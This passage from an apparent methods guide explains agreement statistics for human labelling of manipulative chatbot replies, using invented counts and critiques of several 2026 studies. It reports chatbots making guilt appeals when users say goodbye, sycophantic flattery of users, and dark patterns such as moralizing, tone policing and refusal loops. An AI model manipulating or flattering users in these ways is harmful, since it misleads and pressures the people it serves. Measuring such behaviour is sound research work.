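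Their procedure draws pairs of ratings rather than whole articles. Pairs from the same article probably resemble each other, because a confusing article is likely to divide everyone. An interval that treats the pairs as independent may therefore be too narrow. Drawing whole articles would give a more cautious interval.

### Weighted κ for ordered severity

Now suppose that A and B return to the guilt appeals they found and grade them as mild or severe:

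| | B: none | B: mild | B: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: none | 160 | 10 | 0 | 170 |
| A: mild | 10 | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| A: severe | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 170 | 23 | 7 | 200 |

The raters gave identical grades to 174 responses, and ordinary κ falls to 0.51. Ordinary κ treats a disagreement between "mild" and "severe" the same as one between "none" and "severe". *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) presents a version that gives partial credit when the grades are close.

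The agency first chooses a penalty for each kind of disagreement, such as 0.5 for grades one step apart and 1 for grades two steps apart. A and B were one step apart on 26 of the 200 responses and never two steps apart, so their average penalty is 26 × 0.5/200 = 0.065. Raters drawing grades at random with the same totals would be one step apart on 20.36% of responses and two steps apart on 5.95%, for an average penalty of 0.2036 × 0.5 + 0.0595 = 0.161. Weighted κ is 1 − 0.065/0.161, or 0.60.

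Many researchers square the distances instead, so that a one-step disagreement is penalised a quarter as much as a two-step one. With those penalties, weighted κ is 0.71. The same 200 pairs of grades have produced 0.51, 0.60 and 0.71, and someone who tried all three could publish only the highest. The agency should therefore choose its penalties before anyone sees the labels, and report which ones it used.

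Weighted κ is also the wrong statistic if the agency plans to report the share of responses with any guilt appeal. That share depends on the boundary between "none" and "mild", where the weighting penalises disagreement only lightly, so the relevant figure is the κ of 0.61 from the original yes/no table. Weighted κ suits a claim about severity, such as that one app's guilt appeals are harsher than another's.

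### Intraclass correlation for numerical scores

Some studies ask raters for a score, for example from 0 to 100 for how manipulative a response is. Suppose A gives five responses scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and B gives them 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The ordinary correlation between the two sets is a perfect 1.00 because B's scores rise in step with A's, even though B's are always 20 points higher. If the agency counts every score above 45 as manipulative, A finds one manipulative response in five and B finds three.

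The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. In this example, the variance between responses is 250, the variance between the two raters' average scores is 200, and the residual variance is 0. The ICC for absolute agreement is 250/(250 + 200), or 0.56. The ICC for consistency leaves out differences between the raters' averages, so it is 250/250, or 1.00.

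Consistency between raters is enough when a study only ranks responses, but the study needs absolute agreement when a threshold turns the scores into a percentage, as in the agency's case. *CogManip* rescaled the scores to give every rater the same average and spread, which removed the differences between raters that lower absolute agreement but not consistency.

*Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) sets out six forms of the ICC, which differ in whether the same raters score every item, whether those raters represent a larger pool, and whether the final data will contain single scores or averages. Reporting only that "the ICC was 0.85" therefore doesn't identify which form was used. Some of the coefficients above are also ICCs. Hayes and Krippendorff equate α for two raters and evenly spaced scores with an ICC that Karl Pearson and colleagues published in 1901.

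### One rater or an average of several

Averaging the scores of several raters cancels out some of their errors. Suppose the responses' true scores have a variance of 1 and each rater's errors also have a variance of 1. The reliability of one rater is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. If three raters make independent errors, the error in their average has a variance of 1/3, and the reliability of the average is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

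Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the general formula in 1910. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.50 and k = 3, this is 1.5/2, or 0.75 again. Five raters would bring it to 0.83.

The figure to report depends on how many people score each response in the main sample. If three people will score every response and the agency will use the average, 0.75 is the right figure. Often, three people score a trial batch and then divide the remaining thousands of responses among them. Each of those later scores comes from one person, so its reliability is 0.50, and quoting 0.75 would make the data look much more reliable than they are.

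Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha, leads to the same mistake. Hayes and Krippendorff say that it suits measuring the reliability of averaged ratings but does not measure how far raters agree. Cronbach's alpha is 1.00 for the two raters who were always 20 points apart.

The formula also relies on the errors being independent, so it overstates the benefit of averaging when raters share the same mistakes.

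The Spearman-Brown formula can also be applied to yes/no labels, with some care. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) describes κ as directly analogous to an intraclass correlation. Putting a κ of 0.61 into the formula with three raters gives a reliability of 0.82 for the share of raters who flagged a response (none, one, two or three out of three). A majority vote discards part of that information.

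### Several labels for each response

Suppose A and B also answered two other yes/no questions, on whether each response returned the user's goodbye and whether it cast doubt on the user's own perception:

| Label | Both yes | Only A | Only B | Both no | Percent agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt appeal | 20 | 10 | 10 | 160 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Returns the goodbye | 90 | 2 | 2 | 106 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
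| Casts doubt on perception | 1 | 9 | 9 | 181 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| All 600 decisions pooled | 111 | 21 | 21 | 447 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The pooled κ is a respectable 0.80, but κ is barely above zero for the label "casts doubt on the user's perception". When A applies that label, B nearly always disagrees. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would have no reason to distrust a headline about chatbots that make people doubt themselves.

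The pooled figure is even higher than the average of the three separate ones, which is 0.54. Pooling calculates chance agreement as if all three labels were equally common, at 22%, although one is common and another is rare. A and B therefore get credit for both knowing that chatbots often return a goodbye and seldom question anyone's perception, which they could know without reading the responses.

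*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) shows why separate figures are useful. The study used a language model to label more than 1,300 papers on AI benchmarks according to five criteria, and it reports α for each criterion on a subset that people had also labelled. Values ranged from 0.48 to 0.73 between human labellers, and from 0.29 to 1.00 between humans and the model.

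Averaged over the five criteria, the model's agreement with people (0.69) was slightly higher than people's agreement with each other (0.64). These averages don't show that the model could replace a human labeller, because its agreement with people was only 0.29 on whether a benchmark tests a connected process rather than isolated tasks. The model judged that 27.3% of papers met this criterion, compared with 8.8% for the humans, so it was clearly applying a different standard. Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

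The 1.00 for whether a benchmark reports costs also calls for caution. The model's rates for all five criteria match whole numbers of papers out of 33. If the comparison set had 33 papers, the model labelled only two as reporting costs, and perfect agreement on two positive cases is weak evidence.

Labels that exclude one another, such as "none", "mild" and "severe", share one coefficient, but labels that can both be present, such as "guilt appeal" and "false urgency", each need their own. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a note on software for annotating text, makes a similar distinction between one coefficient for how well coders recognise the whole set of topics and a separate yes/no coefficient for each topic. The overall coefficient can help while a team is still revising its codebook, but a published percentage for one tactic needs that tactic's own coefficient.

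### Where the cut-offs come from

Most papers compare their coefficient with a published scale. The most familiar is from Landis and Koch:

| κ | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch needed consistent wording for κ values in one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients from Winnipeg and New Orleans into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They call the divisions in their scale "clearly arbitrary" and justify them only as benchmarks for discussing that example. The neurologists put only 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients in the same class. Calculated from the published counts, κ is 0.21 for Winnipeg and 0.30 for New Orleans. The scale calls both values "fair", which may understate how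 serious the disagreement is for a patient.

The stricter convention comes from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Carletta (1996) urged computational linguists to adopt that field's methods, and they adopted its cut-offs too. In her summary, values above 0.80 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.80 allow tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio report that the original wording about 0.67 was even more guarded, and that by 2004 Krippendorff was calling 0.80 "a pretty low standard". They describe deciding what level is adequate as "little more than a black art", and they give no calculation connecting either number to the errors an unreliable label would cause.

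Rystrøm and colleagues cite Landis and Koch for the view that an α above 0.60 is moderate, but the original scale was written for κ and calls that range substantial. They also warn against applying such conventions dogmatically.

Verbal labels for κ are of limited use, as A and B's result shows. Their κ of 0.61 is "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. If B had missed just one of the 20 guilt appeals that both flagged, κ would have been 0.58, which is only "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

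It is more useful to ask whether the disagreement could change the claim. A and B both flagged the same 10% of the responses, and only one of them flagged another 10%. If the agency wants to say that more than one farewell response in twenty contains a guilt appeal, the sample supports that even if none of the disputed responses contains one. If it wants to say that more than 15% do, the answer depends on how many of the disputed responses contain one, and a κ of 0.61 is too low to support the claim.

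An agency that needs a fixed minimum should choose it in advance and estimate the probability that the true agreement is below it. For the newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff put the probability that the true α was below 0.70 at about 1%, and below 0.80 at about 95%. A similar rough calculation for A and B gives about a 75% probability that their true κ is below 0.667.

### Matching the statistic to the study

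Each of these designs also calls for an interval and the underlying counts or scores:

| Study design | Statistic | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed raters label every item yes or no | Cohen's κ | If other people will label the rest, report α as well |
| Several raters, with the same number of labels on every item | Fleiss' κ | Whether one rater is much stricter than the others |
| Rotating raters with gaps | Krippendorff's α | Whether raters skipped the hard items |
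| Severity scale | Weighted κ for two raters; α for ranks with more raters or gaps | Who chose the penalties, and when |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation | Absolute agreement or consistency; one rater or an average |
| Several labels per item | A separate coefficient for each label | The lowest coefficient, and any label with very few positive cases |

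## Why agreement statistics mislead when a behaviour is rare or very common

Suppose A and B now label 200 farewell responses from another app, one that uses guilt appeals less often. These counts are also invented:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| A: no | 10 | 178 | 188 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The raters disagree on 20 responses, as they did in the original sample, so percent agreement is still 0.90. But κ has fallen from 0.61 to 0.11.

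κ is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreements to the number expected by chance. In the original sample, A and B disagreed 20 times and 51 disagreements were expected by chance, so κ was 1 − 20/51, or 0.61.

In the new sample, each rater flagged only 6% of the responses. Two people flagging 6% at random would disagree on 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 11.3% of the responses, or about 22.6. A and B disagreed on 20, nearly as many, so κ is 1 − 20/22.6, or 0.11.

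The same thing happens when a behaviour is very common. If A and B had both flagged 178 responses and both cleared 2, κ would again be 0.11. Krippendorff's α is similarly low, at 0.12 for the new sample. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, a paper that generalises Fleiss' κ, warns that the problem affects all κ-like measures.

A κ based on so few positive cases is also imprecise. The fuller interval formula gives a range from −0.10 to 0.32. If the raters had agreed on four guilt appeals instead of two, with each still flagging 12 responses, κ would have been 0.29.

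### Whether this is a paradox

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this pattern in 1990 as one of two paradoxes of κ. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both. The second, which Hayes and Krippendorff considered disqualifying, is that κ can be higher when raters differ more in how often they say "yes". The effect can be large. In two of the paper's tables with 60% agreement, κ is 0.13 when one rater says "yes" to 60 of 100 items and the other to 70, but 0.26 when they say "yes" to 60 and 30.

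Low κ despite high agreement is paradoxical only if κ is supposed to measure the raters' skill. A and B may have been just as careful with the new app as with the original, so it seems unfair to give them a lower score because the new app gave fewer manipulative responses.

But κ also reflects how well the raters' labels separate guilt appeals from everything else in a particular sample, and they do this less well in the new sample. B confirmed 20 of A's 30 flags in the original sample but only 2 of 12 in the new one. This should worry an agency that wants to publish a rate of guilt appeals for the new app, even if it has no complaint about the raters.

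### Why κ does not transfer between samples

The effect is large even if the raters' skill stays the same. Suppose each rater has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other makes the same mistake.

If 100 of 10,000 responses are manipulative, each rater flags 80 of those and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. On average, both raters flag 64 of the manipulative responses and about 25 of the harmless ones. Each rater therefore flags 575 responses, but they have only 89 flags in common. Repeating the calculation for other samples gives:

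| Share of responses that are manipulative | Share each rater flags | Percent agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 5.75% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Percent agreement rises while κ falls, and neither change has anything to do with the raters' ability. For two such raters, κ has a simple formula:

κ = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [flag rate × (1 − flag rate)]

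As manipulative responses become rarer, the top of this fraction shrinks towards zero, but the bottom does not because each rater still flags 5% of the harmless responses. Most flags are then mistakes, and raters who make mistakes independently rarely make them on the same response.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) derives a similar result for raters whose sensitivity equals their specificity. Their percent agreement is the same at any prevalence, but κ falls to zero as the behaviour becomes absent or universal. For example, two raters who each correctly label 90% of manipulative responses and 90% of non-manipulative ones agree on 82% of responses. Their κ is 0.64 if half the responses are manipulative and 0.07 if 1% are.

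Real raters often make the same mistakes, which makes κ higher than the formula predicts, so the 0.10 illustrates the effect but is not a forecast for any particular app.

This matters because researchers often enrich their samples. If one response in 100 is manipulative, the agency's raters would have to read about 5,000 responses to see 50 cases. Searching for responses that look suspicious and mixing them with ordinary ones takes much less work. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a short teaching note, also recommends balancing positive and negative cases in a reliability study, because κ falls as the sample becomes unbalanced.

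Balancing the sample helps show whether raters can recognise the behaviour at all, since a sample with two cases can hardly show that. But the resulting κ applies only to the balanced sample. If an agency reported a κ of 0.58 from an enriched sample next to the rate of guilt appeals in live traffic, readers might assume that flags in live traffic are equally consistent. For the raters in the table, κ in live traffic would be 0.10.

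If the agency knows the probability with which it selected each response, it can weight the counts to match live traffic and calculate κ from the weighted counts. It can't do this if someone picked the suspicious responses by hand.

Comparisons between studies or between labels need the same caution. A κ of 0.46 for a tactic found in 10% of responses and a κ of 0.58 for one found in half of them could come from equally skilled raters.

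### Prevalence- and bias-adjusted κ

Statisticians have proposed several replacements for κ. One of the simplest is prevalence- and bias-adjusted κ (PABAK), which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin suggested in 1993. It replaces the counts for the two kinds of agreement with their average, and does the same for the two kinds of disagreement.

In the original sample, A and B agreed on 20 "yes" labels and 160 "no" labels, which average 90. In the new sample, they agreed on 2 and 178, which also average 90. Averaging therefore gives both samples the same table, with 90 responses in each agreement cell and 10 in each disagreement cell. Chance agreement is then 0.50, so PABAK is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80 for both samples.

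With two categories, PABAK equals twice the percent agreement minus 1, which is the same as the coefficient S. It therefore contains no information that percent agreement doesn't. It removes the effect of prevalence by ignoring whether the raters agreed on 20 guilt appeals or 2.

Shankar and Bangdiwala note that Byrt and colleagues also wanted researchers to report two indices alongside κ. The bias index is the difference between the two disagreement cells divided by the number of items, which is 0 in both samples here. The prevalence index is the same calculation for the two agreement cells, which gives −0.70 in the original sample and −0.88 in the new one. With these, readers can at least see how lopsided the labels were.

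### The case for Gwet's AC1

Gwet's alternative, AC1, still corrects for chance agreement but models it differently. He assumes that raters sometimes know the right label and sometimes guess, and that a guess is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Two raters can agree by chance only if at least one of them guesses, and they then agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that at least one rater guesses.

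Nobody can observe which labels were guesses, so Gwet estimates that probability from the average share of items the raters flagged:

probability of a guess = 4 × flag rate × (1 − flag rate)

The probability of a guess is 1 if the raters flag half of the items, and it approaches 0 as flags become very rare or nearly universal. For the original sample it is 4 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.51. Chance agreement is half that, 0.255, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.255)/(1 − 0.255), or 0.87. For the new sample the probability of a guess is 0.226, chance agreement is 0.113, and AC1 is 0.89.

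As guilt appeals become rarer, κ falls sharply while AC1 rises slightly, because the two statistics calculate chance agreement differently. Chance agreement rises from 0.745 to 0.887 for κ but falls from 0.255 to 0.113 for AC1.

The argument for Gwet's approach is reasonable. When A and B both clear "Talk soon!", they probably do so because they read it and saw nothing wrong. The chance model behind κ would produce about 177 shared "no" labels in the new sample, so A and B get almost no credit for the 178 they actually shared. In Gwet's example, two raters both found a trait in 118 of 125 people and disagreed about the other 7. Scott's π is −0.03, which he finds counterintuitive because he would expect such raters to be highly reliable. AC1 for the same table is 0.94.

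But the raters in that example never agreed on a single person without the trait. One picked out two people as lacking it, and the other picked out five others. Whether the raters are reliable depends on what the labels are for. They would do well enough for confirming that nearly everyone has the trait, but would be useless for finding the exceptions.

For manipulation, the rare label is usually the one that matters. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, with "yes" and "no" swapped, two raters each flag 5 of 100 responses but never flag the same one. They agree that the other 90 are harmless. κ is −0.05, but AC1 is 0.89, the same as for A and B in the new sample. An agency could therefore report "excellent agreement (AC1 = 0.89)" even though the raters never agreed that a response was manipulative.

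The assumption about guessing is also open to doubt. Gwet treats a lopsided split as a sign that raters seldom guessed, but acknowledges that a random label may not always be equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Suppose two raters know that guilt appeals are rare and tick "yes" for 6% of the responses without reading any of them. They would agree on about 89% of the responses, and their AC1 would be about 0.87, the same as A and B's in the original sample, where A and B agreed on 20 guilt appeals.

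AC1 also depends on how common the behaviour is, so a value from one sample may not hold in another. For the raters with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, AC1 is 0.59 when half of the responses are manipulative and 0.89 when 1% are. κ, by contrast, falls for these raters as the behaviour becomes rarer.

Shankar and Bangdiwala found that prevalence affected AC1 less than κ, but they prefer another coefficient, the B-statistic. Its numerator is the sum of the squared agreement counts for the two labels. Its denominator is the sum, over the two labels, of one rater's total multiplied by the other's. For A and B, the B-statistic is 0.87 in the original sample and 0.89 in the new one. These values match AC1 to two decimal places, so the objection to AC1 applies here too.

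### Positive and negative agreement

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting two figures, positive agreement and negative agreement. Positive agreement is the share of the raters' "yes" labels that the other rater matched. In the original sample, A and B gave 60 "yes" labels between them, and 40 of these had a match (two for each of the 20 responses they both flagged), so positive agreement is 40/60, or 0.67. In the new sample it is 4/24, or 0.17. Negative agreement is the same calculation for "no" labels. It is 320/340, or 0.94, in the original sample and 356/376, or 0.95, in the new one.

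| Statistic | Original sample | New sample | Two people flagging 6% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| κ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| AC1 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Positive agreement | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Negative agreement | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Only κ and positive agreement separate the original sample clearly from the other two columns.

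*Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) defends single coefficients against Cicchetti and Feinstein's proposal. It argues that a single coefficient is meant to give a broad picture, and that someone with a question about one category can calculate a coefficient for that category. This is fair, but how often chatbots make guilt appeals is a question about one category, so a broad coefficient can't support a claim about it.

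Positive agreement does not correct for chance. If two raters flag responses at random and at the same rate, their expected positive agreement equals that rate, so it would be 0.90 if each flagged 90% of responses. Negative agreement is more informative when a behaviour is this common.

Correcting positive agreement for chance gives κ. In the new sample, positive agreement is 0.167 and chance would give 0.06, so the corrected figure is (0.167 − 0.06)/(1 − 0.06) = 0.11. This calculation is exact when both raters flag the same share of responses. κ is therefore worth reporting alongside positive and negative agreement, to check whether much of the higher figure is due to chance.

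### When a low κ is a real warning

Researchers sometimes cite the "kappa paradox", in which extreme base rates produce a low κ despite high agreement, to explain away results that deserve more attention. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum and had a language model make small edits, to see whether the edits changed other models' verdicts on who was to blame. Two people checked 100 of the edited dilemmas. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an edit had caused unintended changes, with a κ of −0.04. The paper attributes this and several similar results to the paradox.

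The paper also gives the share of dilemmas for which each reviewer said "yes", 19% and 8%, and this is enough to rebuild the table. The reviewers gave 27 "yes" labels in total and disagreed on 25 dilemmas, so they can have agreed on only one "yes":

| | Reviewer 2: yes | Reviewer 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: yes | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| Reviewer 1: no | 7 | 74 | 81 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

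The first reviewer saw unintended changes in 19 dilemmas and the second in 8, but they agreed on only one of the 26 flagged dilemmas. Two people flagging at random at those rates would have agreed on 1.5 on average. Positive agreement is 0.07 and negative agreement is 0.86, yet AC1 is 0.67, which looks respectable. Even with these uneven base rates, κ could have reached 0.54 if all 8 of the second reviewer's flags had been among the first reviewer's 19.

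The low κ therefore reflects the reviewers' real failure to identify the same edits. The disagreements may well involve only minor artefacts, such as shifts in tone, as the paper says, and both reviewers judged that every dilemma kept its core conflict. But the study measures how models respond to small changes in wording, so it would be useful to know which edits introduced unintended changes.

The paradox better explains another of the paper's results. For 98% of the dilemmas, the reviewers agreed on whether the edit had changed the intended feature, but κ was 0.00. One reviewer said "yes" every time and the other said "no" twice. κ is always zero when one rater uses only one label and the other uses both, so it doesn't show how well the reviewers would distinguish good edits from bad ones. Percent agreement doesn't show this either, because the sample contains almost no bad edits.

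### When almost every response shows the behaviour

Sycophancy often produces the opposite imbalance. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. An AI judge then labelled the 452 conversations for sycophancy and for rhetorical techniques such as validation (praising the user's insight). The researchers tested the judge on 19 transcripts that the lead researcher had labelled by hand.

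For both sycophancy and validation, the judge agreed with the researcher on 18 of the 19 transcripts, and PABAK was 0.895. Yet κ was 0.64 for sycophancy and 0.00 for validation. The paper reports the number of errors in each direction, which shows where the difference comes from:

| Label | Both yes | Only researcher | Only judge | Both no | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
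| Validation | 18 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The researcher marked one transcript as free of sycophancy and one as free of validation. The judge agreed about the first but not the second. That one transcript in each row accounts for the whole difference between "substantial" agreement on sycophancy and no agreement beyond chance on validation.

A second human coder labelled the same 19 transcripts and found sycophancy in all of them. The judge had labelled two of them "not sycophantic", so its agreement with this coder was 89.5% but κ was 0.00. The first coder had confirmed one of those two labels.

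Frantzi and colleagues describe κ as uninformative for labels like validation and rely mainly on percent agreement and PABAK. They are right about κ, but they attribute its low value to a lack of variation "rather than coder inconsistency". The 19 transcripts include at most one negative case, which is too few to tell which explanation is correct, and PABAK can't make up for the missing negatives.

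This affects the study's conclusions more than its headline rate. The judge found sycophancy in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the model's instructions, and the human coders would probably agree that it was very common. But the study also reports that sycophancy was not associated with opinion change. That finding depends on a comparison with the conversations without sycophancy, and the published percentages imply that there were only about 40 of them. If the judge often labels conversations as non-sycophantic when people would call them sycophantic, the comparison group contains some sycophantic conversations, which could hide a real difference.

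Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, report a similar imbalance in creative writing. They held 24 writing sessions with a Gemini model and used set remarks to elicit five dark patterns. For sycophancy, the user asked whether brushing their teeth with soda was a creative idea. The three researchers then labelled each session separately for each pattern:

| Pattern | Share of sessions, by majority vote | Fleiss' κ |
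|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 91.7% | 0.111 |
| Anchoring (sticking to earlier ideas or conventions) | 41.7% | 0.385 |
| Loop of death (repeating similar content or refusals) | 33.3% | 0.365 |
| Moralizing | 25.0% | 0.446 |
| Tone policing | 20.8% | 0.630 |

The mean κ is 0.387, which the paper calls fair. Sycophancy lowers the mean, but the raters also disagreed a good deal about anchoring. Its κ was 0.385, which prevalence can't explain because anchoring appeared in nearly half of the sessions.

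For sycophancy, the paper offers two explanations. One is that the labels were heavily skewed towards "yes", which raises chance agreement. The other is that the raters had different ideas of what counted as "excessive" agreeableness, a word in the definition. The published κ does not show which explanation is right. With 24 sessions and three raters, exactly two sets of counts produce both a majority "yes" in 22 sessions and a κ of 0.111:

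| Raters who said yes | Sessions, if the labels were mostly unanimous | Sessions, if the raters often split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average pairwise agreement | 0.81 | 0.67 |

In the mostly unanimous version, near-universal sycophancy explains much of the low agreement statistic, although the raters never all agree that a session is free of it. In the other version, they split on half of the sessions, which suggests that the threshold is unclear. Both versions fit Li and colleagues' description of their chart of individual counts as mostly dark for sycophancy, meaning that most raters said "yes". The two explanations can also both be true.

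Rating more sessions of the same kind would not help much, because nearly all of them would be sycophantic too. The researchers could instead add some replies that most people would consider honest, such as a chatbot explaining that soda is bad for teeth, and some that are merely polite. If the raters agreed that the honest replies were not sycophantic but disagreed about the polite ones, the problem would be the threshold for calling a reply sycophantic. If they agreed on both kinds, the low κ in the original sessions would mostly reflect the shortage of non-sycophantic replies.

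### What to report together

No single coefficient is enough when a behaviour is rare or very common. Studies should report the counts for each label (with more than two raters, the number of items flagged by none, one, two and so on), positive and negative agreement, and κ or α with an uncertainty interval. They should also state how the sample was drawn, because an enriched sample changes all of these figures. PABAK or AC1 can be added for comparison with other studies, but neither should be reported alone.

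The agency's report on the new app might read: "Two raters labelled 200 randomly chosen farewell responses. Each flagged 12 as guilt appeals, and they agreed on 2 of these. Positive agreement was 0.17, negative agreement was 0.95 and κ was 0.11 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.32)." These figures show that the raters mostly agree on which responses are harmless but seldom agree on which are manipulative. Reporting only "Agreement was 90%" or "AC1 was 0.89" would be equally accurate but would not show this difference.

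## How to run the human annotation

An agreement statistic is informative only if the raters had a real chance to disagree. If A and B had written the codebook together, or could see each other's answers as they worked, even a κ of 0.95 would show little about whether other people could apply the definitions. The agency therefore has to decide who the raters are, what they see and when they may talk to each other before the labelling starts, because it can't undo most of these decisions afterwards.

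### Preparing the codebook and the raters

Annotation should start with a pilot. A few people label perhaps 50 farewell replies with the draft codebook, compare their answers and rewrite the rules that caused trouble. They then discard those replies, because the new rules were written to settle disputes about them and agreement would probably be higher than on fresh replies. If the rules change a lot, the agency should run another pilot on new replies.

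For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded scripted walk-throughs of five popular companion apps and annotated the screens for dark patterns. The whole team annotated the first round, then reworded unclear questions, split one that had attracted many annotations into two, and dropped those that had attracted few or none. Dropping rarely used questions is reasonable for cataloguing an app's main problems, but riskier for measuring prevalence. If 2% of replies contain a tactic, a random pilot of 50 replies has a 36% chance of containing no example of it.

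People who did not write the codebook should label the main sample. Its writers remember what they meant by each rule, so they can agree by relying on things they never wrote down. Other raters have only the text, so if agreement falls when they take over, the codebook is missing something that its writers know.

An app's own users make poor raters while they are in the middle of a conversation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns at scripted points. Participants could flag anything manipulative, but 80% of them flagged none of the scripted turns. Participants overall flagged only 4% of the sycophantic turns, although sycophancy was associated with the highest rate of following the chatbot's recommendations (77%). Some may have noticed a tactic and not bothered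 to flag it, but an agency that counted users' flags would still miss most of the behaviour, so raters need to read transcripts as their main task.

Training should include practice replies that stay out of the main sample. A trainer who explains a rule aloud also needs to write the explanation into the codebook, or agreement will depend on who heard it. Raters who keep missing clear cases should not continue. But the agency shouldn't require raters to match the trainer on borderline replies, because that would raise agreement only by excluding people who judge those replies differently from the trainer.

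### What raters should not see

Raters should not know which company's model wrote a reply. Deleting the model's name from the file is not always enough, because the chatbot may mention the name in its reply or have a recognisable style. The agency could mask names in the replies, much as *MentalManip* replaces the characters' names in its film dialogues with "Person1" and "Person2". It could also ask raters at the end to guess which app wrote each of a few replies. If they do much better than chance, the blinding partly failed.

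In an experiment, raters also should not see the researchers' script for the model, because the model does not always follow it. Poonsiriwong's team had human coders check whether the conversations contained the intended dark patterns, and found "substantial but imperfect agreement" with the script.

Showing raters the classifier's label does more damage. In the original sample of 200 farewell replies, A and B disagreed on 20. Suppose both could see the classifier's label and, on 10 of those 20, the rater who had disagreed with it switched to match it. If five of these replies became "yes" and five became "no", percent agreement would rise from 0.90 to 0.95 and κ from 0.61 to 0.80, although neither rater had become better at recognising guilt appeals. The classifier would also look more accurate, because the raters had copied some of its labels.

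Each rater should read the replies in a different random order, because standards drift over time. After reading a hundred desperate pleas, a rater may see a mildly clingy goodbye as harmless. If the raters read one app's replies on Monday and another's on Friday, this drift will look like a difference between the apps. If they all use the same order, their standards may drift together, which makes agreement look higher than it would be with other raters.

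Raters should label independently. They can send questions to a coordinator, who sends written answers to all of them. If an answer changes a rule, the raters need to recheck the replies they labelled under the old one.

### Agreement first, then adjudication

The agency should calculate agreement before anyone discusses the labels. Adjudication resolves disagreements between raters, so a coefficient calculated afterwards does not measure how consistently they apply the codebook.

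Discussion works well for catching slips, such as a rater missing the last line of a reply. It works less well for settling close calls, because the more senior or more stubborn rater may win. The agency could instead give the disputed replies to a third rater who can't see the earlier labels. It should mix in some undisputed replies, or the third rater will know that every item is contentious.

In the later rounds, Rauh and colleagues had two researchers annotate each app independently. Each pair then met to match up annotations of the same pattern and document fundamental disagreements. They recorded 87 cases of misleading or hidden information and four disagreements about such cases. They used two annotators mainly to find more of the patterns in a complicated app, not to reach full agreement. That approach suits a catalogue, but a prevalence study has to treat a pattern that only one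 rater noticed as a disagreement, because the other rater's lack of annotation counts as labelling the pattern absent.

Some studies drop the disputed items, which can distort the result. Dropping the 20 replies that A and B disagreed on gives a rate of 20/180, or 11%, but the rate across all 200 replies could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, depending on how many of the disputed ones contain a guilt appeal. Adjudication can't settle every dispute, because some reflect different views of what manipulation is.

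The agency should keep every individual label, along with the rater, the time and the codebook version, and record the adjudicated label in a separate column. Someone who has only the final labels can't recalculate agreement, tell whether one rater was much stricter than the others, or count the replies on which raters were closely split.

Some replies should also appear twice, far enough apart that the rater is unlikely to remember the first answer. This measures each rater's consistency with themselves and helps to explain disagreement between raters. A and B disagreed on 10% of replies. If each of them also changed their label on about 10% of the repeats, carelessness or vague rules could account for all of that disagreement. If they almost never changed their labels, they probably have different standards, and taking more care will not resolve the disagreement. A few repeats are not enough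 to distinguish these two cases. For a rater who changes 4 labels out of 40, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 23%. The main counts should exclude the repeat labels so that no reply counts twice.

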